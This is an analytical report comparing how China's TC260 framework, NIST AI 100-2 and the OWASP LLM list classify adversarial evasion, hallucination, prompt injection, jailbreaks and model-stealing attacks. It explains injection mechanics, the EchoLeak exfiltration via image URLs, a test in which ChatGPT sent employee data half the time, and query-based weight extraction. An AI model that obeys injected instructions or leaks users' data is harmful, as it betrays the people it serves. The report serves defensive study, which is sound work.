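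Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. This is good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, but not of how often they succeed, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked uncertain or included in the sample.

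### Two clauses for one photograph

Clause 3.1.1(f) of version 1.0 covers only adversarial attacks and would match NIST's evasion class. Its successor in version 3.0, clause 2.1.1(c), matches only partly because it combines adversarial attacks with other injection attacks.

The new wording is also ambiguous. It describes attackers who construct adversarial samples, or insert malicious instructions into the input, and lead the model to bypass its guardrails and output illegal information. The Chinese grammar leaves open whether the part about guardrails applies to the adversarial samples too. If it does, the clause is mainly about tricking chatbots, and the stickers on the stop sign hardly fit. The broader reading, in which that part applies only to the malicious instructions, is more plausible because clause 2.2.2(a) uses almost the same term for attacks on the sensors of robots and vehicles.

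The robustness clause, 2.1.2(c), has barely changed since 2024. TC260 attributes the problem to the non-linearity and large scale of deep neural networks, which leave them vulnerable to complex, changing environments and to malicious interference. Non-linearity can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier with 1,000 features is linear, and researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters in 2004. A large number of features is enough to make a model vulnerable. Vassilev and colleagues mention that image models may also be vulnerable because they rely on fragile features that don't correspond to what people see.

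The clause's most important difference from NIST is that it covers both attacks and ordinary changes. Clause 2.2.2(a) does this even more plainly, listing adversarial examples, sensor interference and fake signals in the same sentence as blocked views and sudden changes of light. NIST's evasion class requires an adversary. An error caused by an attacker covering part of a stop sign belongs under NISTAML.022, but the same error caused by snow has no NIST identifier. Both Chinese clauses therefore match the evasion class only partially.

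### Errors that need no attacker

A language model produces text by estimating which token is likely to come next. When its training data contain little about a question, it can still produce a plausible answer, such as an invented court case with a convincing name and date. TC260 gives a similar explanation of hallucination in clause 2.1.1(a), saying that models approximate a complex world from limited data and that judgements based on statistics cannot be absolutely reliable. The clause covers false and invented output, as well as output that departs from the context the model was given, such as a summary that misreports a document.

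Clause 2.1.3(f) separately covers inaccurate or incomplete information about individuals. This is often the same technical failure, but TC260 lists it under data because it treats the problem as poor handling of personal information, which harms the person's rights.

Clause 2.1.2(b) covers bias, which can enter through the data or through developers' choices, such as which features to use and how to weight them. Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions, and its managers used to reject qualified applicants from one region. The model lowers its loss by reproducing those rejections, so it performs well by the measure the developers chose. This makes bias harder to notice than an ordinary error.

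Explainability, in clause 2.1.2(a), is a different kind of problem because a model nobody can explain may still give correct answers. TC260 is concerned that people cannot easily predict such a model's outputs, fix its faults or establish who is responsible for them. NIST AI 100-2 discusses explainability as a tool. Some researchers use explanation methods to look for backdoors, and Severi and colleagues used them to design better poisoning attacks on malware detectors.

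NIST classifies only attacks, so it has no class for any of these problems. It lists Misaligned Outputs (NISTAML.027) among attacks that violate a system's integrity, so that entry does not cover hallucination that occurs without an attack.

OWASP comes closer with Misinformation (LLM07:2026). The previous edition's entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, lists hallucination as a major cause and biased or incomplete training data as others. It also discusses users who trust a model too much to check its output. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition gives more attention to wrong answers that lead to wrong actions. In its example, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

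OWASP's entry therefore overlaps only partly with hallucination, because TC260 counts the false output itself, while OWASP is concerned with whether someone or something relies on it. The entry overlaps little with bias, since a hiring model can unfairly rank one applicant below another without stating anything false.

| Clause in Framework 3.0 | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP LLM list |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1(a) Hallucination | No counterpart | Partial match: LLM07:2026 |
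| 2.1.1(c) Injection attacks (adversarial examples only) | Partial match: NISTAML.022 and .025 | No counterpart outside language models |
| 2.1.2(a) Explainability | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| 2.1.2(b) Bias | No counterpart | Partial match: LLM07:2026, if the biased output is false |
| 2.1.2(c) Robustness | Partial match: NISTAML.022 and .025, for malicious interference | No counterpart |
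| 2.1.3(f) Inaccurate personal information | No counterpart | Partial match: LLM07:2026 |
| 2.2.2(a) Perception in embodied AI | Partial match: NISTAML.022 and .025, for adversarial examples | No counterpart |

### Do errors and attacks belong in one list?

There are good reasons to list them together, as TC260 does. The passengers in the car are in the same danger whether stickers or snow caused the mistake. The underlying weakness may also be the same, since a model that relies on fragile features can fail whether an attacker or the weather changes them. Real attackers also often use changes that people make innocently, such as cropping or blurring an image.

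An attacker can also exploit a model's ordinary errors. *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security training company SecureFlag, describes a model that recommends a nonexistent software package. An attacker who expects this publishes malicious code under the invented name, and developers who follow the model's advice install it. Because the attacker doesn't tamper with the model, a list restricted to attacks on models could easily omit the hallucination that made this possible.

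However, testers need different evidence for errors and for attacks. To find out how a classifier handles snow, they can photograph a representative set of snowy signs and count the mistakes. If it misreads two in a thousand, its error rate will probably stay about the same while the conditions do. An attacker searches for a change that causes a mistake, rather than picking signs at random, and then uses it repeatedly. The classifier with 1,000 features would pass almost any test with random noise but still fail against such an attacker.

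The remedies differ too. Adding winter photographs to the training data should help with snow, but it offers little protection against an attacker who adapts to the retrained model. For hallucination, SecureFlag recommends RAG, human review and checking facts against an authoritative source before an agent acts. None of these would help the car recognize the stop sign, and RAG can make prompt injection easier.

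On balance, a common list is useful for deciding what could go wrong but is a poor basis for testing. The robustness clause, 2.1.2(c), is the most troublesome case because a developer could test a model only in bad weather, report good results under the clause, and learn almost nothing about how the model would withstand an attack.

### Defences against evasion

Many proposed defences have failed soon after publication. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later got around 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, each designed against a particular defence. A defence that has faced only well-known, ready-made attacks has not been seriously tested. Vassilev and colleagues think three approaches have held up better than the rest.

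**Adversarial training** creates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. The developer looks for weights that keep the loss small even under the strongest attack. This takes a lot of computation because the software has to generate new attacks throughout training, and it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

The stop-sign classifier shows why accuracy can suffer. Suppose 900 of its features each add 0.001 to the score and the other 100 each add 0.011, for a total of 2. The attacker can subtract 0.005 from each feature, or 5 in all. If the developer drops the 900 weak features, the score falls to 1.1, but the attacker can subtract only 0.5, so the answer stays correct. However, the classifier also loses 900 pieces of weak but real evidence that would have helped with other photographs.

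**Randomised smoothing** adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose there are two possible labels, the noise on each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy copies get the winning label. Then it is mathematically guaranteed that no change to the input with a straight-line length below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left.

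With σ = 0.1, about 90% of the noisy copies of the original photograph would get the label "stop sign", and the guarantee would cover changes up to a length of about 0.13. The attacker's 1,000 changes of 0.01 have a combined length of about 0.32. The guarantee is correct but too small to stop this attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that smoothing usually provides certified answers for only some test inputs and also reduces accuracy.

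**Formal verification** tries to prove that no change within the bound can alter the answer. For the simple classifier, the proof takes one line. If each feature can move by 0.003, the score can fall by at most 1.5, from 2 to 0.5, so the label cannot change. A deep network has far too many interacting parts for such a short proof. An early system, Reluplex, could verify only small networks. Later systems handle larger networks, but they still need a lot of computation, scale poorly, and support only certain mathematical operations.

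The March 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 still describes resisting evasion while keeping accuracy as an open problem, and it considers the trade-off between the two inherent. It also lists testing multimodal models, which combine images, text and other data, as an open challenge, because some studies found that these models resist attacks better and others found them vulnerable to attacks on several kinds of data at once.

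Even a guarantee that small changes can't fool the model would not have stopped the man with the wigs, because his changes were large. A person might have noticed them. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice for language models, which is to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool and to design the system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it. That is sensible for classifiers too. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied passed its uncertain cases to human analysts, so an attacker who only made the model uncertain still had to get past a person.

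TC260's countermeasures are much more general. In version 1.0 (2024), TC260 calls for secure development standards that remove as many flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible and enhance robustness (clause 4.1.1(b)), constant improvement in explainability (4.1.1(a)), and protection against interference while a model is running (4.2.1(a)). The measure most relevant to hallucination is the use of technical means to identify untruthful outputs (4.2.3(a)). TC260 lists it among the remedies for cognitive risks, beside measures against cognitive warfare, although it classifies hallucination itself as an inherent risk.

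These clauses set goals without naming a method or a test, or mentioning that the goals can conflict. Vassilev and colleagues report trade-offs between robustness and accuracy, and between robustness and fairness, so a developer who strengthens a model against attacks could make it treat different groups less fairly. Clause 4.1.1(b) sets less discrimination and more robustness as goals in the same sentence, with no guidance for developers who can't achieve both.

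Better tests would help, but the science of measuring AI safety is still relatively immature in China and elsewhere, according to Sheehan and Singer's Carnegie Endowment analysis. A usable standard for evasion would have to specify at least how large a change the attacker may make and how much the attacker knows about the model. For example, the stop-sign classifier is provably safe when the attacker can change each feature by 0.003, but fails at 0.005.

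## Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A language model is often easier to mislead than an image classifier, because an attacker can write instructions to it, whereas fooling a classifier usually requires searching for a change to the image that makes it give the wrong answer. The instructions may be in the user's message, or in an e-mail or web page that the model reads on the user's behalf. NIST gives these attacks two main identifiers, and OWASP puts them first on its list. TC260 covers them across several clauses, none of which uses the usual Chinese term for prompt injection.

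### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of tokens. Developers usually put labels between them, but these labels can also be text.

cyt0809 (2026), in *Day 10｜45 次提示注入*, a post on a Taiwanese site for developers, demonstrates the consequence with a small product-help assistant. The program joins the developer's instructions to the user's message with a label that marks where the message starts. In one case, the user types a copy of the label in the middle of his message. In the other, the developer's own instructions end with a sample conversation that contains the label, and the user sends only the last part of the text. The developer's instructions differ between the two cases, yet the model receives exactly the same 79 characters.

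Suppose a program joins a developer's instructions and a message into one text and doesn't send the position of the boundary between them. If two different sets of instructions, each joined with some message, produce the same text, no method can work out from that text alone which instructions the developer wrote, because it would have to give two different answers for the same input.

Developers of chat models can partly solve the problem by reserving special tokens for the labels and stopping users from entering them, which keeps the boundary between labelled passages intact. However, the model still processes every token with the same weights, and nothing in that calculation prevents a passage labelled as a document from affecting the output as an instruction would. Training can make this less likely but can't rule it out.

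Users also sometimes want the model to follow instructions in a document. For example, a user who tells an assistant to do what Maria asks in her e-mail needs it to follow Maria's instructions, but not those in a stranger's text that she forwarded. Labeling the whole message as an e-mail doesn't distinguish her instructions from the stranger's.

NIST AI 100-2 compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field, such as the box for a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database fixes the meaning of the command before it processes the surname. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because the same words can be a command in one sentence and a quotation in the next.

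### Direct and indirect attacks

NIST AI 100-2 distinguishes the attacks mainly by who carries them out. In a direct prompting attack (NISTAML.018), the attacker is the system's main user. Direct prompt injection is the subset in which the attacker's instructions come after more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to bypass restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusal to help with a crime.

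In indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), a third party plants instructions in a document or web page that the model will read, and the victim is often the application's user. The attacker needs control over the document or page, which NIST calls resource control, but doesn't need an account with the application.

Suppose an online shop has a chatbot. A customer whose messages get it to write insults has jailbroken it. A supplier who hides an instruction in a product description telling the chatbot to recommend that product above all others has used indirect prompt injection. The shop can close the customer's account, but that won't stop the supplier, who may never have used the chatbot.

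The two kinds of attack serve overlapping objectives.

| Attacker's objective | Direct prompting attack | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | In NIST's index, though not among the goals its text lists for direct attacks | Making the model do a long, pointless task first, or telling it not to use its search tool |
| Integrity violation | Manipulating an agent's tool calls | False summaries, hidden sources, recommendations of fraudulent products |
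| Privacy compromise | Extracting the system prompt or private material in the model's input | Forwarding the user's e-mails to the attacker |
| Misuse enablement | Jailbreaks | Not in the index |

The last cell is reasonable, since the person who wants the forbidden output is normally the one typing. But NIST AI 100-2 also lists jailbreaking as a technique of indirect injection, where an outsider uses it to override the system prompt. "Jailbreak" therefore refers to both a purpose and a set of techniques, and NIST's definition covers only the purpose.

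The text of NIST AI 100-2 uses the identifier NISTAML.016 for indirect attacks on availability and NISTAML.017 for time-consuming background tasks, but neither identifier appears in the index.

Indirect injection can also spread. An e-mail could instruct an assistant to send similar e-mails to everyone in its user's address book, and the recipients' assistants would then do the same. The first e-mail would work as a computer worm written in plain language. NIST AI 100-2 describes this as a possibility, not as something that has happened.

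### How jailbreaks get past safety training

Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. One family of jailbreaks exploits the conflict between these goals. The attacker frames a request, for instance as role-play, so that the model's training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse.

Another family of attacks exploits gaps in safety training. A model learns from a wide range of text, but developers train it to refuse harmful requests on a much narrower range. It may therefore understand a harmful request in an uncommon language but fail to refuse it. NIST calls this mismatched generalisation. Making a model more capable can widen these gaps unless safety training keeps up.

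Attackers can also automate the search for effective prompts. One method uses one model to write prompts and another to score the target model's answers, and requires only the ability to query the target. Another method adapts the gradient techniques used to create adversarial examples. An attacker can use the weights of a downloaded open model to find a prompt, then try it on a closed model, where it sometimes works too.

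NIST AI 100-2 cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an undesired behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. However, finding such a prompt may take more skill or patience than most attackers have. The report defends testing before release because it can block many routes of attack and increase the effort required, even if it can't prove that no route remains.

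### How the Framework's wording changed

Version 1.0 of the Framework never names prompt injection. Three of its clauses come close, in the English that TC260 published:

- The robustness clause, 3.1.1(c), refers to "malicious interference and inductions". The Chinese word for the latter, 诱导, means leading or coaxing someone into something.
- The data leakage clause, 3.1.2(d), lists "deceptive interactions" among the causes of leaks.
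- Clause 3.2.1(a), on content safety, warns that a model without robust security mechanisms may produce illegal or damaging output if users' inputs contain harmful content.

None of these clauses describes the attack well. Clause 3.1.1(c) attributes the problem to the size and non-linearity of neural networks, which doesn't explain why a model would obey instructions in a stranger's e-mail. Clause 3.2.1(a) comes closest to describing jailbreaks, but it assumes that the harm is visible in the input, whereas many jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look harmless. It also concerns users, so it doesn't cover instructions that a third party plants.

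For version 2.0, the Science and Technology Daily's mention of adversarial attacks is too general to establish whether TC260 named prompt injection in 2025.

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists injection attacks among the inherent risks of models. Clause 2.1.1(c) is headed 注入攻击威胁, "the threat of injection attacks". Neither that clause nor the four on agents use the more specific term 提示注入, "prompt injection". Chinese lawyers do use the term. Mondaq's commentary on the May 2026 rules for agents, for example, lists it first among the ways to hijack an agent's goal.

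Clause 2.1.1(c) improves on version 1.0 by describing the technique, which is to insert malicious instructions into the input. However, it doesn't distinguish a user's message from a document the model has retrieved, so it can cover both kinds of injection but doesn't alert developers to the second. The only result it names is illegal output, but an injected instruction that makes a model hide a source from its user or send the user's files to a stranger produces no illegal text in the ordinary sense. What counts as illegal also depends on the country, while NIST's misuse category depends on the restrictions the system's owner has chosen.

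The other results are in other clauses.

| Clause in Framework 3.0 | Part of the problem it covers | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP LLM list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1(b) Unreliable safety mechanisms | Weak safety training, and open models whose safeguards users bypass | Partial match: NISTAML.018, for jailbreaks | Partial match: LLM01:2026 |
| 2.1.1(c) Injection attacks | Malicious instructions in the input | Partial match: NISTAML.018 and .015 | Partial match: LLM01:2026 |
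| 2.1.2(c) Robustness | Coaxing that leads to wrong decisions | Partial match: NISTAML.018 and .015 | Partial match: LLM01:2026, for language models only |
| 2.1.3(d) Poisoning | Tampered documents, web pages and memories | Partial match: NISTAML.015 | Partial match: LLM01:2026 |
| 2.1.3(e) Irregular data processing | Coaxing a model into revealing what it absorbed in training | Partial match: NISTAML.018 | Partial match: LLM01:2026 |
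| 2.2.1(b) Agents' reasoning and planning | Outside interference that hijacks an agent's goal | Partial match: NISTAML.015 | Partial match: LLM01:2026 |

OWASP covers prompt injection and jailbreaks in one entry because LLM01:2026 includes any input that affects the model's behaviour in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* calls the 2026 edition the third version of the list and reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row.

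### EchoLeak in all three documents

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

The attacker sent an employee an e-mail from outside the company with instructions in its text. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. When he later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot retrieved the e-mail as background material along with the company's own documents. It followed the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer then tried to load the image, which sent the address, with the information inside it, to the attacker. The e-mail got past Microsoft's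 existing filter against injected instructions.

The attack combined known weaknesses. NIST AI 100-2, published a few months before the disclosure, mentions that attackers may exfiltrate data through image rendering.

| Part of the incident | Framework 3.0 | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP LLM list |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's instructions reach the model in an e-mail | 2.1.1(c), and loosely 2.1.3(d) | NISTAML.015 | LLM01:2026 |
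| Copilot follows them | 2.2.1(b), if Copilot counts as an agent | NISTAML.015 | LLM01:2026 |
| Confidential data leave the company | No good fit among the inherent risks | NISTAML.039, compromising connected resources | LLM02:2026 |
| The display loads an unchecked address | Loosely 2.1.4(b), on flawed components | Discussed under NISTAML.036, leaks from user interactions | LLM10:2026 |

The gap in the Framework column is surprising, because the attack was meant to leak data. Clause 2.1.3(e) mentions leaks caused by coaxing and malicious attacks, but it refers to sensitive information hidden in the model's parameters. Copilot had looked up the stolen information a moment earlier rather than learning it in training. Version 1.0's clause on leakage, 3.1.2(d), would have fitted better, since it covers leaks from AI applications in general without specifying where the information is stored.

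A regulator is unlikely to excuse a company because of this. The first half of 2.1.3(e) covers improper use of data while a service is running, and someone could stretch it to include EchoLeak. But two careful people could classify the incident differently under version 3.0, while they would probably agree under NIST or OWASP.

### One entry or several clauses

Spreading one mechanism over several clauses makes incidents harder to count. If one company records its injection attacks under 2.1.1(c), another under poisoning and a third under agents, none of the three totals shows how common prompt injection is. It also makes inadequate testing easier. A developer could check that a chatbot refuses to produce illegal text when a user tries to trick it, then report success under 2.1.1(c) without ever testing it with a malicious e-mail.

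The Framework's approach also has advantages. The model's developer controls its safety training, whoever runs the document store decides which outsiders can add to it, and the application's builder decides what the model may send out, so separate clauses make it easier for each party to see its own duty. Because the Framework describes results, it also stays useful when attack techniques change. A hijacked agent is a problem under 2.2.1(b) whether the attacker used a hidden sentence or a technique that is unknown today.

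OWASP's single entry is too broad because it covers both a customer jailbreaking a chatbot and a third party turning a chatbot against a customer. NIST's division by attacker is the most useful of the three approaches for choosing a defence, because monitoring and banning users can stop only attackers who are users.

TC260's best option is probably to keep its clauses on results and add a sentence to 2.1.1(c) about instructions in retrieved material. The addition would take almost no effort and would cover the attack route used in EchoLeak.

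### Getting round restrictions and doing harm

The documents differ most on misuse. NIST's misuse enablement category (NISTAML.04) covers bypassing a system's restrictions, whatever the attacker wants to do afterwards. NIST AI 100-2 argues that the same techniques often work on different models and for different kinds of misuse, so a taxonomy can describe the techniques without listing the harms.

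TC260 classifies the harms, and version 1.0 lists separate application risks for cyberattacks (3.2.1(d)), crimes such as those involving terrorism, gambling and drugs (3.2.2(b)), and misuse of dual-use (civilian and military) technology (3.2.2(c)). The last includes helping non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Clause 2.2.3(a) of version 3.0 takes the same approach to cyberattacks, warning that people can now carry out complex attacks by giving orders in everyday language. The clause applies whether or not the model was supposed to refuse.

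Three cases show how far the two approaches can diverge.

| Case | NIST's misuse enablement | Misuse clauses in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief jailbreaks a chatbot and gets it to write malicious code | Yes | Yes, 3.2.1(d) |
| A thief has a chatbot polish an innocent-looking e-mail and uses it for phishing | No, since he got round no restriction | Yes, 3.2.1(d) |
| A tester jailbreaks the chatbot and reports the weakness to its developer | Yes, as a technique | No, since nobody did any harm |

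The thief who asks a chatbot to correct an innocent-looking e-mail is the important case. Better refusals wouldn't stop him unless the chatbot also refused to correct honest people's e-mails. A developer who relied only on NIST's category would miss him, because NIST set out to classify attacks on AI systems and he didn't attack one. TC260's clauses do cover him, but a developer can't tell from them what to test, because "prevent drug crime" is not a property of a model that anyone can measure directly.

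Some defences apply whatever jailbreak technique an attacker uses. In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 tells developers to exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training (4.1.2(c)). NIST AI 100-2 discusses the same idea as training data sanitisation. If a model has never learned how to make a nerve agent, a successful jailbreak is much less useful to the attacker. However, NIST AI 100-2 warns that excluding this data may also make the model worse at general tasks and at recognising harmful content. Removing the knowledge after training (unlearning) seems less dependable, since attackers have recovered knowledge that models had supposedly lost.

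TC260 also asks providers to remove features that people might abuse and restrict services to their intended scope (4.2.2(a)), and to improve their ability to trace the end use of AI (4.2.2(b)). Tracing is one of the few measures that might catch someone using AI for phishing, though only after they have sent some e-mails, and it requires providers to monitor honest users as well.

### How well the defences hold

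Developers try to stop injection by training models to give more weight to the system prompt than to a document, marking untrusted text in the input, and running separate models that look for malicious instructions or harmful answers. NIST AI 100-2 points out that these detectors can also be attacked successfully, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. SmoothLLM, which adapts randomised smoothing, runs the model on several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt and combines the answers. This multiplies the number of queries and can make the answers worse.

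@IT's *ChatGPTを「AIへのプロンプトインジェクションは防げない」前提で守る方法 OpenAIが解説* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, summarises an OpenAI post of 11 March 2026 that describes a 2025 test by security researchers. The user asked ChatGPT to search the day's e-mails for information about the process for new employees. One e-mail looked like a routine project update but also contained instructions, presented as an approved compliance procedure, to collect employees' names and addresses and send them to an outside system. ChatGPT sent the data 50% of the time.

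This result is a weak measure of defences in general, because it comes from one e-mail and one request, with no undefended model for comparison, on a product that OpenAI has since changed. Another e-mail might have succeeded far more or less often. Still, the result is strong evidence against treating the model's own judgement as a security barrier, because the attacker chooses the e-mail and can send it again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds half the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five will succeed.

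Good results in a small test wouldn't be very reassuring either. A defence that fails against 18% of attacks would pass 15 tests in a row about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes roughly 300 tests without a failure, and the result applies only to attacks like those the testers tried.

According to @IT, OpenAI concluded that developers should treat prompt injection like social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates a person. A company doesn't expect its customer service staff to see through every lie, so it limits the refunds they can make. OpenAI doubts that filters between the agent and the outside world will catch sophisticated attacks, because spotting a malicious instruction is about as hard as spotting a lie.

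It therefore looks for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the system, and a sink, an ability the attacker could use to cause harm. In EchoLeak, the source was the inbox and the sink was the automatic loading of images from an address the model had written. Blocking either would have stopped the attack, but blocking the sink was better because an assistant that can't read e-mail isn't much use.

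ChatGPT has such a measure, called Safe Url. When it detects that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, it asks the user to confirm or has the agent find another way. @IT reports no failure rate for it. If it stopped nine out of ten leaks the model would otherwise allow, the 50% rate in OpenAI's test would fall to 5%. An attacker who sent twenty e-mails would still have a 64% chance of getting something out, assuming each attempt was independent. A limit that doesn't depend on detection, such as giving the assistant no access to employees' addresses, would hold however many e-mails arrived.

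NIST AI 100-2 recommends designs based on the same assumption. An application can use several models with different permissions, so that the one reading strangers' e-mails can't reach confidential files, or it can let the model interact with untrusted sources only through a narrow interface. TC260's version 1.0 has one similar measure, a "data safeguard" on the output of sensitive personal information and important data (4.2.1(b)). It applies to such output whatever caused it, so it would have been relevant to EchoLeak. But its stated purpose is legal compliance, and a safeguard that checked only the visible text of an answer could easily have missed data in an image URL.

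## Stealing a model and extracting its data

In the EchoLeak attack, the AI system was used to steal data from a company's files. An attacker may also steal from the AI system itself by taking the file that holds the model's weights, building a copy of the model from its answers, finding out what was in the training data, or reading the hidden text in the model's input. The first two mainly hurt the company that paid for the model. Extracting training data mainly hurts the people the data describe, and exposing hidden text hurts whoever built the application.

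### Stealing the weights

A trained model is a file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without paying, remove its safeguards, and compute the gradients needed for white-box attacks. Thieves can get it the way they get other valuable files, such as by using a stolen password, exploiting a flaw in a server or bribing an employee. Models can also leak without a break-in. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

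In version 3.0 of the Framework, TC260 mentions stolen weights only as a result of flaws in computing infrastructure (2.1.4(a)). That clause wouldn't cover the LLaMA leak, which involved no such flaw. The leak would fit the "stealing and tampering" clause of version 1.0 (3.1.1(d)), where TC260 didn't specify how the model is stolen.

NIST's nearest category is Model Extraction (NISTAML.031), but it only partly fits an intruder who copies the weights from a server. The intruder's objective fits, since NIST counts the theft of a model as a privacy compromise. However, none of the six capabilities that NIST lists for attacks on predictive AI covers copying the weights. The closest is control of the model, which means being able to change the parameters, and this intruder only reads them. The supply-chain heading in NIST's index doesn't cover this theft either, because it contains only model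 poisoning.

Stolen weight files therefore have no counterpart in NIST AI 100-2, which deliberately leaves conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies. But a company that used only NIST's index as its checklist could defend its model against clever queries and still leave the weight file on a poorly protected server.

OWASP's first list, in 2023, ended with LLM10 Model Theft, which covered both stolen model files and copies made through queries. The 2025 edition dropped that entry and moved the part about queries to a new one, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which it defines as letting users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences. Copying a model file doesn't require running the model, so it falls outside this definition. The new entry still recommends access controls on the places where companies store models and cites an article about the LLaMA leak. Both appear to be left over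 from the old entry.

Unbounded Consumption is LLM06 in the 2026 list. Respan still lists a copied model among the consequences. Invicti describes the new version mainly as attackers running up the owner's costs, and HackerDNA, a security training company, doesn't mention copying under this entry in its summary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. LLM06:2026 is therefore at best a partial match for copying a model by querying it, and theft of the model file has had no entry of its own since 2025.

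### Copying a simple model exactly

An attacker who can only send queries can sometimes recover the weights without ever seeing the file. Logistic regression, a simple kind of predictive model, shows how. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights and b is the bias. (This "bias" is just a number and has nothing to do with discrimination.) The attacker can reverse the last step by computing the log-odds:

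ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Suppose a lender's model has two features and returns the probability that a borrower will default. The attacker needs three queries:

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2 | b = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ = 1 − (−2) = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0474 | −3 | w₂ = −3 − (−2) = −1 |

He now has the whole model and can work out any answer himself. For the borrower (1, 1), the total is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so the probability is 50%.

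A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns: d weights and one bias. Each query gives one equation, so the attacker generally needs d + 1 queries, or 1,001 for a model with 1,000 features. Florian Tramèr and colleagues published this kind of attack in 2016 and used it against commercial prediction services.

Rounding the probabilities does little to stop the attacker. If the lender returned 0.12, 0.73 and 0.05, the attacker would calculate a bias of −1.99 and weights of 2.99 and −0.95, which are close enough to match the lender's results for nearly every borrower.

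Returning only "approve" or "refuse" works better, but it doesn't stop the attack. The attacker can take one borrower whom the model approves and one whom it refuses, try the midpoint between them, and keep halving the gap until he finds where the answer changes. Twenty halvings narrow the gap to about a millionth of its original size. With 1,000 such points he can usually work out the boundary between approval and refusal, so the attack takes roughly 20,000 queries instead of 1,001. He can then copy the model's decisions but not its probabilities, because doubling every weight and the bias would change the probabilities without changing any decision.

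Large neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. One obstacle is that swapping two units inside the network, along with their connections, doesn't change any output, so queries can't reveal which arrangement the original has. An attacker can still try to build a model that behaves the same way.

*Model Extraction*, an assessment by the US research organisation RAND, rates these attacks as low to moderate in difficulty and high in consequence. RAND considers them relatively easy when the owner has no access controls or query limits, and harder when the model's outputs are complex. It also notes that an attacker can search the copy for weaknesses before attacking the original.

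OWASP cites the attack on Proofpoint's e-mail protection (CVE-2019-20634) in both the entry on consumption and *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, where it blames disclosed training data. According to the public vulnerability record, the cause was instead that Proofpoint's software put its scores in e-mail headers. The researchers trained their copy of the model on those scores. If the record is right, this is model extraction from leaked outputs and belongs in the same category as the example of the lender's model.

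### One layer of a production language model

In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that queries could reveal exact information about commercial language models too. Their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacks the last step of the calculation. A language model first reduces everything it has read to a list of numbers, whose length is the hidden dimension. Its output layer then turns that list into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. If h is the hidden list, W the weights of the output layer and z the list of logits, then

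z = Wh

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension, and this gives the model away. Imagine a tiny model with a vocabulary of four tokens. An attacker sends three prompts and gets these logits:

- (1, 2, 3, 0)
- (3, 1, 4, 5)
- (2, −1, 1, 5)

The third list is the second minus the first. If every further list is also a combination of the first two, the model must be computing its four scores from only two underlying numbers, so its hidden dimension is two. For a real model, the attacker collects thousands of lists and counts how many are independent. If the hidden dimension is 1,024, the 1,025th list is a combination of the earlier ones.

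The attacker can also recover the output layer, W, from the same lists, but only up to a change of coordinates. The lists show which combinations of scores are possible, but he can't tell from them which underlying coordinates the model uses.

Commercial interfaces didn't return full lists of logits. OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias feature let customers raise the logit of any token. The researchers could raise four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, beside a fixed reference token, and so recover the logits for the whole vocabulary in small batches.

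"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the whole output layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. The attack also found the hidden dimension of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's output layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OWASP's 2025 entry cites the paper and advises developers to restrict both logit bias and the probabilities their models return.

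The researchers obtained only one layer out of many, so they did not have a working copy. The result matters because the companies had kept even the models' dimensions secret, and the researchers found them using only a feature meant for ordinary customers.

### Distillation

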